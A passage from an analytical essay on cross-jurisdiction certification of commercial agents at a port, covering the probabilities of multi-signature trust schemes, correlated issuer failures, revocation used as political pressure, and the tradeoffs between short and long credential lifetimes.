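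If a relying party accepts any one of n trust anchors, and each has an independent probability p of certifying a given impostor, the chance that the impostor gets in is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Rotterdam example used the same formula for breaches. If the relying party instead demands signatures from at least k of the n anchors, the chance is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i anchors out of n. An honest agent fails when more than n − k anchors refuse it. The same formula gives the chance of that, with the probability of refusal in place of p and the sum starting at n − k + 1.

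Suppose, for illustration, that three blocs each have one anchor, and that each anchor has a 5% chance of certifying an impostor and a 20% chance of refusing an honest agent.

| Signatures required | An impostor gets in | An honest agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Whether a second signature is worthwhile depends on how many impostors there are and what they cost. If 1,000 agents approach the port and ten are impostors, requiring a second signature keeps out 1.35 more impostors on average but turns away 95 more honest agents. This is worthwhile only if an impostor costs the port at least 70 times as much as a lost customer. Requiring a third keeps out only 0.07 more impostors and turns away another 380 honest agents, so an impostor would have to cost more than 5,000 times as much as a lost customer. The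 port could reasonably ask for one signature to quote a price and two to release a container, but it would almost never have reason to ask for three.

Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, shows that requiring multiple signatures can work. According to Syta and colleagues, its software accepts a list of relays only if a majority of its directory servers (nine at the time) have signed it. They doubt that nine is enough against a determined state. The servers' operators also belong to a community whose members broadly trust each other, unlike the jurisdictions considered here.

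### When the signatures aren't independent

The table is misleading if all three anchors are in one bloc, because a single government may be able to give orders to all of them. Suppose each still has a 5% chance of certifying the impostor, but 4 percentage points of this come from an order that all three would obey. The impostor then gets in 7.0% of the time if one signature is required, 4.0% if two are required and still 4.0% if three are. Three American anchors, or three Chinese ones, therefore give little more protection than one against their own government.

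Anchors in different blocs can fail together too. An American or European issuer asked to certify a Shenzhen company will probably look it up in the Chinese register, so one false entry there could put American, European and Chinese signatures on a false certificate. A weakness in an algorithm that all three issuers use would have the same effect. Blocs that share sanctions will also tend to refuse the same companies.

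Requiring every bloc's signature gives each bloc a veto. A bloc in a dispute with the shipping company's government could stop the company from trading with the port, even though the port is somewhere else. Blocs could also use the veto to bargain, so they would probably refuse more than 20% of the time.

Accepting signatures from any two of the three blocs prevents a single bloc from vetoing an agent, but it lets two blocs certify an impostor as one of the third's companies or shut the third's companies out. The port can prevent the impersonation by requiring a signature from the company's home bloc and accepting either of the others as the second. With the same illustrative numbers, an impostor gets in 0.5% of the time and an honest agent fails 23.2% of the time. This gives the home government a veto, but it usually has that power over its own companies anyway. The port can only apply this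 rule if it can see which blocs signed, so the blocs shouldn't merge their signatures into one that hides this.

### Revocation as pressure

An issuer can also revoke a credential it has already issued. In June 2026 GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies, and by early August several large banks had used a Greek and a Chinese issuer before moving to the Russian state's own, according to Mediazona's *HTTPState. Seven Russian banks have moved to a certificate authority* (2026). How much pressure an issuer can apply depends partly on how long its credentials last.

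| | One-hour credential | One-year credential |
|---|---|---|
| How the issuer stops the agent | It doesn't renew the credential | It publishes a revocation |
| When this takes effect | Within an hour, everywhere | When each relying party gets the news |
| Evidence of the decision | Possibly none, since an outage looks the same | A signed record |
| Can the port overrule it? | Only by accepting an expired credential | Yes, by ignoring the revocation |
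| If a thief copies the key | The credential soon expires, if the thief can't renew it | It keeps working wherever the news hasn't arrived |
| What the issuer learns | When the agent is active | Little, unless relying parties check online |

Short credential lifetimes are better against thieves but worse against a hostile issuer, because an agent that renews hourly needs the issuer's cooperation 8,760 times a year. They also make ordinary outages more serious. Web certificate logs have to be available 99% of the time, which by Valsorda's calculation allows nearly 22 hours of downtime in three months. CAs can switch to another log during an outage, but an agent that renews hourly with an equally reliable issuer could lose most of a working day.

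To cut off the holder of a long-lived credential, an issuer must revoke the credential publicly, so others can question the decision. If the issuer says a key was stolen, the port may want to stop accepting it at once. If the issuer gives no reason, or cites sanctions that don't apply in the port's country, the port could keep dealing with the company. This is risky because the issuer may know something it can't disclose. A port could ask issuers to log a reason for each revocation, and honour unexplained revocations for only a few days while the company responds.

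The first section's arrangement of a long-lived certificate for the company and hourly credentials for its agents provides most of both advantages. The agents' credentials expire quickly, so a thief who copies one agent's key has little time to use it. The company renews those credentials itself, so the outside issuer can't stop the agents by staying silent and would have to revoke the company's certificate publicly or refuse to renew it at the end of the year. But a thief who steals the company's private key can create agents until relying parties learn of the revocation, so the company should keep that key in secure hardware.

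The company can also collect certificates from all three blocs while relations are good. At a port that requires two signatures, it could then lose any one certificate and keep trading while it looked for a replacement. Under the home-bloc rule, this protects it only against foreign issuers, because its own government could still stop it by revoking its home-bloc certificate.
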